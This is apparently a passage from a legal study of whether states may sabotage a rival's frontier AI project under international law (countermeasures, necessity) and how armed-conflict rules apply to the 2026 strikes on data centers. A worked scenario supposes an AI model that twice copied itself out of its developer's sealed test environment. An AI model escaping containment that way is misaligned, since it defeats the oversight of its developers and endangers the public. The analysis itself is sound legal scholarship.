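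*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, observed that lawyers have paid less attention to the plea of necessity in cyberspace than to self-defense or countermeasures. Article 25 of the state responsibility articles sets out the conditions for the plea. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice accepted these conditions as customary law, required a state to meet all of them, and said that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met them.

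#### An essential interest

The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, the water supply and banking as essential interests, and Germany includes protecting citizens against serious physical harm. A state trying to keep its population alive clearly meets this requirement. It can also argue that the interest belongs to the international community as a whole, which Article 25 allows.

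State A has a weaker case for necessity if it mainly fears that a rival will keep control of superintelligence and dictate terms, because that is a fear about relative power. If a country's rank in the world were an essential interest, necessity could excuse much of what rivals do to each other. Germany warns against assuming an essential interest "prematurely", and that warning seems to apply here.

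#### A grave and imminent peril

Human extinction is undeniably a grave peril, but State A would have difficulty showing that it is imminent. The Court accepted that a peril is a risk of harm, so State A need not wait for the harm to occur. But the Court also said that fearing a possible peril is not enough. A distant peril can count as imminent only if its realization is already "certain and inevitable", and the Court found Hungary's fears too uncertain.

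State A could argue that a 5% chance of killing everyone is itself the peril, and that this chance certainly exists today. This is a serious argument, since people evacuate buildings over much smaller risks. But at least for a distant disaster, the Court required certainty that it would happen, which is a much higher standard than certainty that it might.

For a nearer danger, a state can invoke necessity despite some scientific disagreement, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The Dutch government says the threatened damage must be "objectively verifiable". State A would therefore need evidence about this model, such as tests in which it repeatedly broke out of its developer's containment. Surveys of what researchers think about AI in general would not be enough.

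#### The only way

A state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even an expensive or inconvenient one. Hungary feared for Budapest's drinking water, but the International Court of Justice found that it could have purified the river water, though at greater cost. Options that need other countries' cooperation also count.

State A usually has several alternatives to sabotage. It can share its evidence, offer to help test the model, or go to the Security Council. If its companies supply the developer's chips or cloud services, it can stop the sales, which is lawful unless a trade agreement prohibits it. These steps may be too slow in the last week before a dangerous model is finished, but a government that watched the project for a year and did nothing will have trouble showing that sabotage was the only option left.

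State A's most helpful precedent is probably the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In 1967, the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no government protested. Everyone seems to have thought it reasonable for Britain to destroy foreign private property to prevent a disaster. But the oil was already in the sea, the ship was not on another state's territory, and Britain had tried other remedies first.

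#### No serious harm to another essential interest

The sabotage must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community. Shutting down a cluster that only trains models will often meet this requirement, since no hospital or bank depends on it. State B may answer that its whole economic strategy depends on the project, and it would have better evidence for this if it had already listed the developer as critical infrastructure. State A can reply that the catastrophe would kill State B's own people too. That reply is strong if the peril is real, so the dispute over this element mostly depends on the evidence for the peril.

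### A state whose own companies are racing

Article 25 also rules out the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The contribution must be substantial, but it need not be the main cause. The Commission deliberately made this rule stricter than the one for other excuses, such as force majeure, which a state loses only if the situation is due to its own conduct. In the Danube case, the Court held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. Hungary had signed the treaty, asked to slow the work down, then asked to speed it up, and finally stopped work.

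Suppose State A has several leading developers of its own. It subsidizes their data centers, exempts them from safety rules so that they can move faster, and has turned down a proposal for joint limits. State B's developer says it is hurrying because it does not want State A's companies to win. These policies are State A's own conduct, even though its companies' actions are not. If the danger comes from a race, State A has very probably contributed to that danger by entering the race and refusing to slow down.

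State A could object that it did not build the model in question, or that stopping alone would only have let State B's developer get there first. Avoiding that outcome may well have been a sensible reason to keep going, but the test in Article 25 is whether a state contributed, and it has no exception for sensible reasons.

The law is unclear on how much a state can contribute to a crisis and still plead necessity successfully. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) rejected the plea partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E* (2006), another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months of the same crisis. Judges might sympathize with State A if its own developers were years behind and its subsidies were small.

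A race also weakens State A's claim that sabotage was the only way to avert the peril. If State A's companies are training similar models, disabling a foreign cluster leaves much of the peril in place, and State A could reduce that part by giving orders to its own companies. Its plea would be much stronger if it first paused its own projects, or at least accepted the limits it wanted State B to adopt, but a government in a race least wants to take those steps. Countries without a frontier AI industry could plead necessity having contributed less to the peril, but few of them could disable a well-defended cluster.

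### Sabotage that involves force

Neither excuse covers the most violent operations. Article 50 rules out any use of force as a countermeasure. Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. The prohibition of aggression is such a norm, so necessity cannot excuse aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity could ever excuse a use of force too small to be aggression, but the Commission did not intend necessity to reopen questions that the rules on force already settle. France says that any measures it might take out of necessity would be peaceful.

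The table applies only if the operation broke a rule. Under the British view of sovereignty, stealing model weights usually breaks no rule, so it needs no excuse.

| Operation | As a countermeasure | Under necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Poor fit, since State B cannot check that State A has deleted its copy | Poor fit, since training continues and another state now has the model |
| Covert corruption of training | Fails while it stays secret | Conceivable, but a corrupted model may be less predictable |
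| Shutdown without physical damage | Best candidate | Best candidate |
| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Barred if it is a use of force, and hard to reverse | Probably barred if it is a use of force |
| Physical strike | Barred | Almost certainly barred |

### A month-long shutdown under both excuses

Suppose that State A obtains internal test results showing that a model in State B has twice copied itself out of a sealed test environment. The developer plans to continue training for two more months. State A sends the results to State B and asks for a pause and an independent assessment. State B has no law on the subject and replies that the decision is the company's. State A then announces that it has locked the developer's training cluster for a month. Nothing breaks, the saved copy of the half-trained model is intact, and the cluster serves no customers. State A's own companies continue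 training models of about the same size.

State A first argues that the sabotage is a countermeasure. It sent State B the test results, so State B knew of the risk, which supports a due diligence claim. It also asked State B to comply. State B's flat refusal to assess the project is about as strong an earlier breach as State A could allege, but it is a breach only if the due diligence duty binds State B, covers AI training and does not depend on actual damage.

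State A should not hold the cluster for a fixed month. If State B orders a proper assessment on the third day, State A must release the cluster then. Choosing the length in advance looks more like a punishment, or an attempt to help State A's own developers.

Reversibility is probably not a serious obstacle, because the machines will work again and training can resume from the saved copy. The developer cannot recover the lost month, but the articles require reversibility only as far as possible. Proportionality is more doubtful, because State A has not suffered any damage yet and a month's shutdown is a heavy response to a missing assessment. State A could cite the aviation arbitration and argue that the principle matters more than the sums involved. The countermeasure probably fails, though a court that followed the environmental cases might accept a shorter shutdown that State A tied to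 the assessment.

State A then pleads necessity. It has an essential interest, and its evidence of the peril is much stronger than a general fear, although two escapes in testing do not prove that a catastrophe is coming. State B loses no public service. But locking the cluster for a month does not remove the danger if the developer resumes afterward, so State A has to explain what the delay would achieve. It might say that independent experts would use the time to examine the model, but that requires State B's cooperation, which State B has refused.

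The plea of necessity still fails because State A's companies are training similar models. A court would face a difficult case if State A had stopped them before locking the cluster and could show that the foreign model would otherwise be finished within days. Even if the court accepted the plea, State A might have to pay for material losses, a question Article 27 leaves open. It would be fair for State A to bear the cost of protecting itself if the developer had broken no law.

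### How the target state may respond

If State A has no excuse, State B's simplest response is to protest, which prevents State A from later claiming that State B accepted the operation as lawful. State B can also use sanctions and other retorsion, which is the safest response to weight theft because it does not require an earlier breach by State A.

State B can also take countermeasures under the same conditions. It might lock a cluster in State A until State A unlocks the first one. Proportionality is easier to show when a state suspends the same obligation that the other side breached. If the sabotage has ended by the time State B discovers it, State B can still use countermeasures to obtain reparation, but it cannot sabotage State A's developers merely to retaliate.

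The law is less clear on whether the victim state's allies may also take countermeasures. Estonia thinks they may, and Costa Rica agrees if the victim asks. France rejects the idea, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. An ally can safely impose sanctions, but it takes a legal risk if it helps to hack State A.

In an emergency, State B might itself plead necessity, for example to justify disabling a server in a third country that is still feeding false data into its developer's systems. Kurosaki doubts that the plea will help much against poisoned models, because it is hard to present a flaw as a grave and imminent peril when nobody has yet seen it do any harm.

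Finally, State B can claim reparation. Restitution might mean unlocking the cluster or deleting stolen weights, and compensation would cover ruined chips and wasted computing time. Lost profits from a model that was never built are harder to prove. A fairly close precedent dates from 1985, when French agents sank the environmental group Greenpeace's ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing a photographer. France eventually admitted responsibility. Both governments asked the UN secretary-general to settle the dispute, and he ruled that France should apologize to New Zealand and pay it $7 million. France separately paid Greenpeace about $8 million after an arbitration. New Zealand had caught two of the agents, however, and a government whose only evidence is unusual entries in a server log will have less to bargain with.

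These remedies depend on the states agreeing about who broke the law first. A lawful countermeasure is not a breach, so the other side cannot lawfully respond with a countermeasure of its own. State A may argue that State B committed the first breach by ignoring a dangerous project, while State B may argue that it had no duty to intervene and that State A committed the first breach by locking the cluster. If State B then locks a cluster in State A, each government can sincerely believe that its own action was a lawful countermeasure and the other's was a breach.

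The International cyber law: interactive toolkit describes a milder version of this dispute. Hackers attack a country's companies, and the suspected state refuses to help. The country's government then enters computers in the suspected state to investigate, and that state protests that this violates its sovereignty. The entry can be a lawful countermeasure, but only if the suspected state was responsible for the attacks.

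A court could decide which state was right. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had acted unlawfully by stopping work and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river. The judgment came eight years after Hungary stopped work. The Court can issue interim orders within weeks, and countermeasures must normally stop once the wrongful act has stopped and a court that can bind both states has the case. But the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, during the *Nicaragua* case, and China has not given one.

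## How the rules change once there is an armed conflict

In the five test operations, State A and State B are at peace. If they were at war, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, would determine what each may attack. It permits some operations that would be plainly unlawful in peacetime, such as destroying a private data center that the enemy's armed forces are using. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck commercial data centers in 2026.

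### Why the same rules bind both sides

The UN Charter governs whether a state may go to war, and a government that starts a war unlawfully has broken the Charter however carefully its soldiers behave. The law of armed conflict governs how the war is fought and binds aggressor and victim equally. The reason is mostly practical, since nearly every government at war says it is defending itself, and if the rules bound only the aggressor, neither side would obey them. Civilians also need protection whichever government is to blame.

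These rules apply as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another, even without a declaration of war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran fired on several of its neighbors. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt conclude in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026) that this bombardment began an armed conflict between Iran and both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

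By the same reasoning, the missile strike in the fifth test operation could itself start an armed conflict. State A would then violate the law of armed conflict as well as the Charter if the developer's data center had no military role.

### Military objectives

A party to a conflict may attack military objectives but not civilian objects, and everything that is not a military objective is civilian. The accepted definition comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the definition also binds them as customary law. It has two conditions:

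1. Effective contribution. The object contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Definite military advantage. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For a data center, the important words are "use", which means what the enemy does with it now, and "purpose", which means what the enemy intends to do with it later. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first condition fairly easy to meet. A center that processes military intelligence meets it, while one that only stores the personnel files of park rangers does not. The second condition excludes more targets because a hypothetical advantage is not enough.

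Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started fires. A drone also damaged an Amazon center in Bahrain, apparently by striking nearby, and it is unclear whether the center was the target. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the three sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups, as Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

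Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. On March 31, state media threatened a dozen American technology companies by name, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech. Iran claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai two days later.

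Iran's own data centers came under attack too. An apparently American or Israeli missile hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11. The digital rights group SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two centers in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23 and had damaged or destroyed centers belonging to at least eight companies by October 8, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said the centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. It also accused two companies in Kyiv of providing soldiers with fast internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data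 centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Ukrainian officials said about 100,000 households had lost service.

On October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. It housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train neural networks, and the third was in Vladimir. Drones also disabled part of a Yandex center in the Kaluga region, and another center, near Vladimir, went completely offline on October 11, as Benson reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). By October 23, drones had also hit a data center of the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing.

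President Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026). He mentioned the Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers but declined to give details.

Russia's explanation is relevant to the legal test, because a center that processes intelligence for an army can be a military objective. But the ministry's statement does not prove its claim, and Russia would also have had to weigh the harm to civilians. Zelensky's explanation is not relevant to the test, because retaliation is not part of the definition of a military objective. Additional Protocol I, to which Ukraine is a party, also prohibits reprisals against civilian objects.

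Ukraine would have a better argument if the Russian armed forces used the Yandex centers. It might also say that its target at Sasovo was the Sasta machine-tool plant, which shares the site and provides a production base for defense companies. The harm to the data center would then be collateral damage, which Ukraine would have had to weigh against the value of hitting the plant. This is harder to argue because Zelensky's remarks suggest that the data center was the target. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both governments' justifications.

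### A contract is not enough

Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a military contract with a data center's owner does not make the data center a target. An armed force must be using that particular facility or be nearly certain to use it in the future. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but this is no evidence that the Pentagon used the Gulf centers that Iran hit. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any armed force stored data or ran AI in the Gulf centers. If one did use them, they think it was more likely running AI, since armies want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delays.

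Having trained a military model does not by itself make a computing cluster a lawful target either. Once training is over and the model runs elsewhere, destroying the cluster does not stop the enemy from using the model.

Klonowska and Schmitt also reject Iran's stated reason for the strikes. An attacker must establish what a building is used for before striking it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful unless the centers were in military use or almost certainly would be. It is unclear from the public record whether either condition was met.

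Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, interpret "purpose" more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract providing for military use of a center's equipment can be enough evidence of what the enemy intends, so an attacker may not have to wait until the armed forces start using the equipment. This is partly compatible with the stricter view, because a contract that reserves particular machines for an army is much better evidence about those machines than a company-wide agreement.

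Alcala and Nasu's other argument would expose AI developers to much greater risk. They write that servers could also qualify as military objectives because of specific capabilities of military interest, such as enough computing power for real-time battlefield simulations. Practically every frontier training cluster is that powerful. If capability were enough, a developer that had never dealt with an army could become a target as soon as a war began. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is targetable, and they say that even a very valuable machine may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives to it. But the leading developers' clusters are valuable because there are few alternatives, so this limit would protect them less than it protects ordinary data centers.

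The two pairs of authors also disagree about backups. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite advantage, though a small one. Alcala and Nasu think it might offer none, in which case the building would not be a military objective.

### Civilian servers in a shared building

Suppose State B's army uses 100 of the 1,000 servers in a building to plan operations, and a missile fired by State A would destroy all 1,000. In the view of the United States and Israel, the whole building is a military objective, so State A does not have to count the other 900 servers as civilian damage. It still has to count harm to civilians inside the building and damage to nearby buildings.

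The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the other view. State A would have to count the civilian servers it can identify and look for a feasible way to spare them, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army's machines. This view protects civilians better, since a government cannot expose 900 private servers to attack just by renting 100. But it may protect them less than it seems to, because attackers can seldom tell which servers are civilian. Buzatu points out in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that cloud systems move work between machines and sites, and that providers deliberately keep outsiders from seeing where it goes.

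Both views require State A to consider foreseeable indirect harm. If patients would die because a hospital lost software it gets from the building, State A must count those deaths. Inconvenience alone does not count, so a few days without a banking app probably would not count unless people went hungry as a result. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function with no physical consequences ever counts.

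### Whether data is an object

The prohibition on attacking civilian objects clearly protects a civilian server, but it may not protect the data stored on it. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that data is not an object, because it is intangible. On their view, wiping a civilian company's files does not violate this prohibition if the machines still work, though other rules might apply. Others argue that this leaves too large a gap in protection, because societies now depend so heavily on data.

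The treaties do not resolve the disagreement. The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024) explains that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does not define "object", and that Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as those that are not military objectives. Whether data is an object matters in practice, since Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of data-wiping malware during the war in Ukraine. It would also affect an assessment of the Gulf strikes, because data that Amazon could not recover would count as civilian damage only if data is an object.

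An AI developer's most valuable asset may well be a file of model weights. If State A deletes the only copy of a civilian model's weights, the developer may lose more than if a missile destroyed half its chips, but only the missile strike clearly violates the rule against attacking civilian objects.

The main targeting rules apply only to "attacks", and there is a related dispute about what counts as one. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes disagreement about operations that only manipulate data. The table shows how both disputes affect the test operations during a war between State A and State B. It covers only the rules on attacks.

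| Operation | Is it an attack? | Developer with no military role | Cluster in current military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | No | Not prohibited by these rules | Not prohibited by these rules |
| Covert corruption of training | Disputed | Disputed, and depends partly on whether data is an object | Generally permitted |
| Shutdown without physical damage | Disputed | Prohibited if the loss of function makes it an attack | Generally permitted |
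| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Yes | Prohibited | Permitted if civilian harm is not excessive |
| Physical strike | Yes | Prohibited | Permitted if civilian harm is not excessive |

### A developer that sells to the armed forces

Leading AI developers increasingly have military customers. According to Buzatu, OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up their airstrikes on Iran in 2026. The Intercept asked whether this made a target of an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips had helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said it depends on what the center is doing at the time of the attack. Past training would not make the center targetable, but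 it could become so if it is currently training a model that an army is using, for example to fine-tune how the model classifies objects.

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and a developer in State B has three clusters. The Northfield cluster runs the developer's current model for State B's army and for ordinary customers. The Southfield cluster is training the next model. The Westfield cluster trained the current model last year and now runs only a public chatbot.

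Northfield is probably a military objective if the army relies on the model to plan operations and would be hampered without it. State A would still have to consider the people who work there and, in the ICRC's view, the civilian machines. Westfield is civilian, even though the army's model would not exist without it.

Southfield is the hard case. If the army has ordered the next model and will use it in this war, the cluster resembles a factory that is building a bomber, and State A could plausibly argue that destroying it offers a definite advantage. If the developer is training a general model that the army might buy, Southfield is closer to a laboratory whose discoveries might someday have military uses. Under the US Defense Department's manual, the advantage does not have to be immediate, but a model due in two years is unlikely to affect a war that both sides expect to end in two months.

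The developer could lose Southfield's protection without noticing. If Northfield is full one week and engineers move some of the army's fine-tuning to Southfield, the training cluster is in military use until they move that work back. State A would probably not know about the move, and it could not lawfully strike on a guess.

The developer's relationship with its own government is not a reliable guide either. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration labeled the company a "supply chain risk," but the defense secretary said the military would keep using Claude for up to six months, as Klonowska and Schmitt recount.

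A safety motive does not help State A's legal case in wartime, just as it does not in peacetime. State A may sincerely fear that the model in Southfield will escape its developer's control, but the danger of an accident does not contribute to State B's military action. State A therefore may not bomb a purely civilian training run, even while it is lawfully bombing State B's air bases. If Southfield is a military objective for other reasons, State A does not need a safety argument to attack it.

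State B must also take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attacks, such as keeping military computing separate from civilian services. Microsoft, for example, reserves data centers in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. Separation makes military sites easier to identify as targets, but it gives an attacker much less excuse for hitting civilian ones. It is difficult to arrange once fighting has begun, and Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risks civilians face.

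### Why wartime strikes do not justify peacetime sabotage

The law of armed conflict does not give states permission to start a war, so the open attacks that three governments have now made on data centers are a poor precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project in peacetime. Many buildings, including every army headquarters, would be military objectives in a war, but neighboring states may not bomb them in peacetime.

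State A also could not make its sabotage lawful by starting a war first. Even if its pilots complied with every rule on targeting, State A would still be responsible for the aggression and owe reparation for the damage. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses from the invasion. Iraq eventually paid more than $52 billion, although the targeting rules would have allowed many of the acts that caused those losses.

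The governments' explanations do not support a new customary rule either, because none of the governments claimed a right to stop another country from developing dangerous AI. Iran and Russia mentioned military and intelligence support, and Ukraine mentioned retaliation. Two of the struck Yandex sites held supercomputers for training neural networks, but Zelensky's justification did not depend on that.

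### What the strikes may change

The strikes are more likely to affect how governments value and protect data centers than what the law permits. Martin notes that data centers are large, immovable, and slow and expensive to replace. The supercomputers at the struck Yandex sites used Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily buy again. Losing them will hardly affect the race between the United States and China, since Russia was already years behind both, but it shows that cheap drones can set back a country's AI industry.

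The Gulf states had planned to attract AI developers with cheap power, and now have to convince them the sites are safe. The cost of insuring assets in the region has risen. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plan for a ten-square-mile AI campus, which Iran has threatened by name. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed.

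Governments may also come to treat private computing power as a military reserve. Soon after the Yandex strikes, Russia issued a decree reserving part of private data centers' capacity for the state, to protect its access to computing. If the armed forces have a claim on that capacity, Ukraine could cite the decree as evidence of intended military use, at least on Alcala and Nasu's reading. The decree could therefore make more Russian data centers lawful targets.

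Other governments may respond by spreading their clusters out, burying them or keeping their locations secret. This would protect developers in a war, but it could make MAIM less stable in peacetime, because hiding clusters from drones also hides them from rivals' inspectors.
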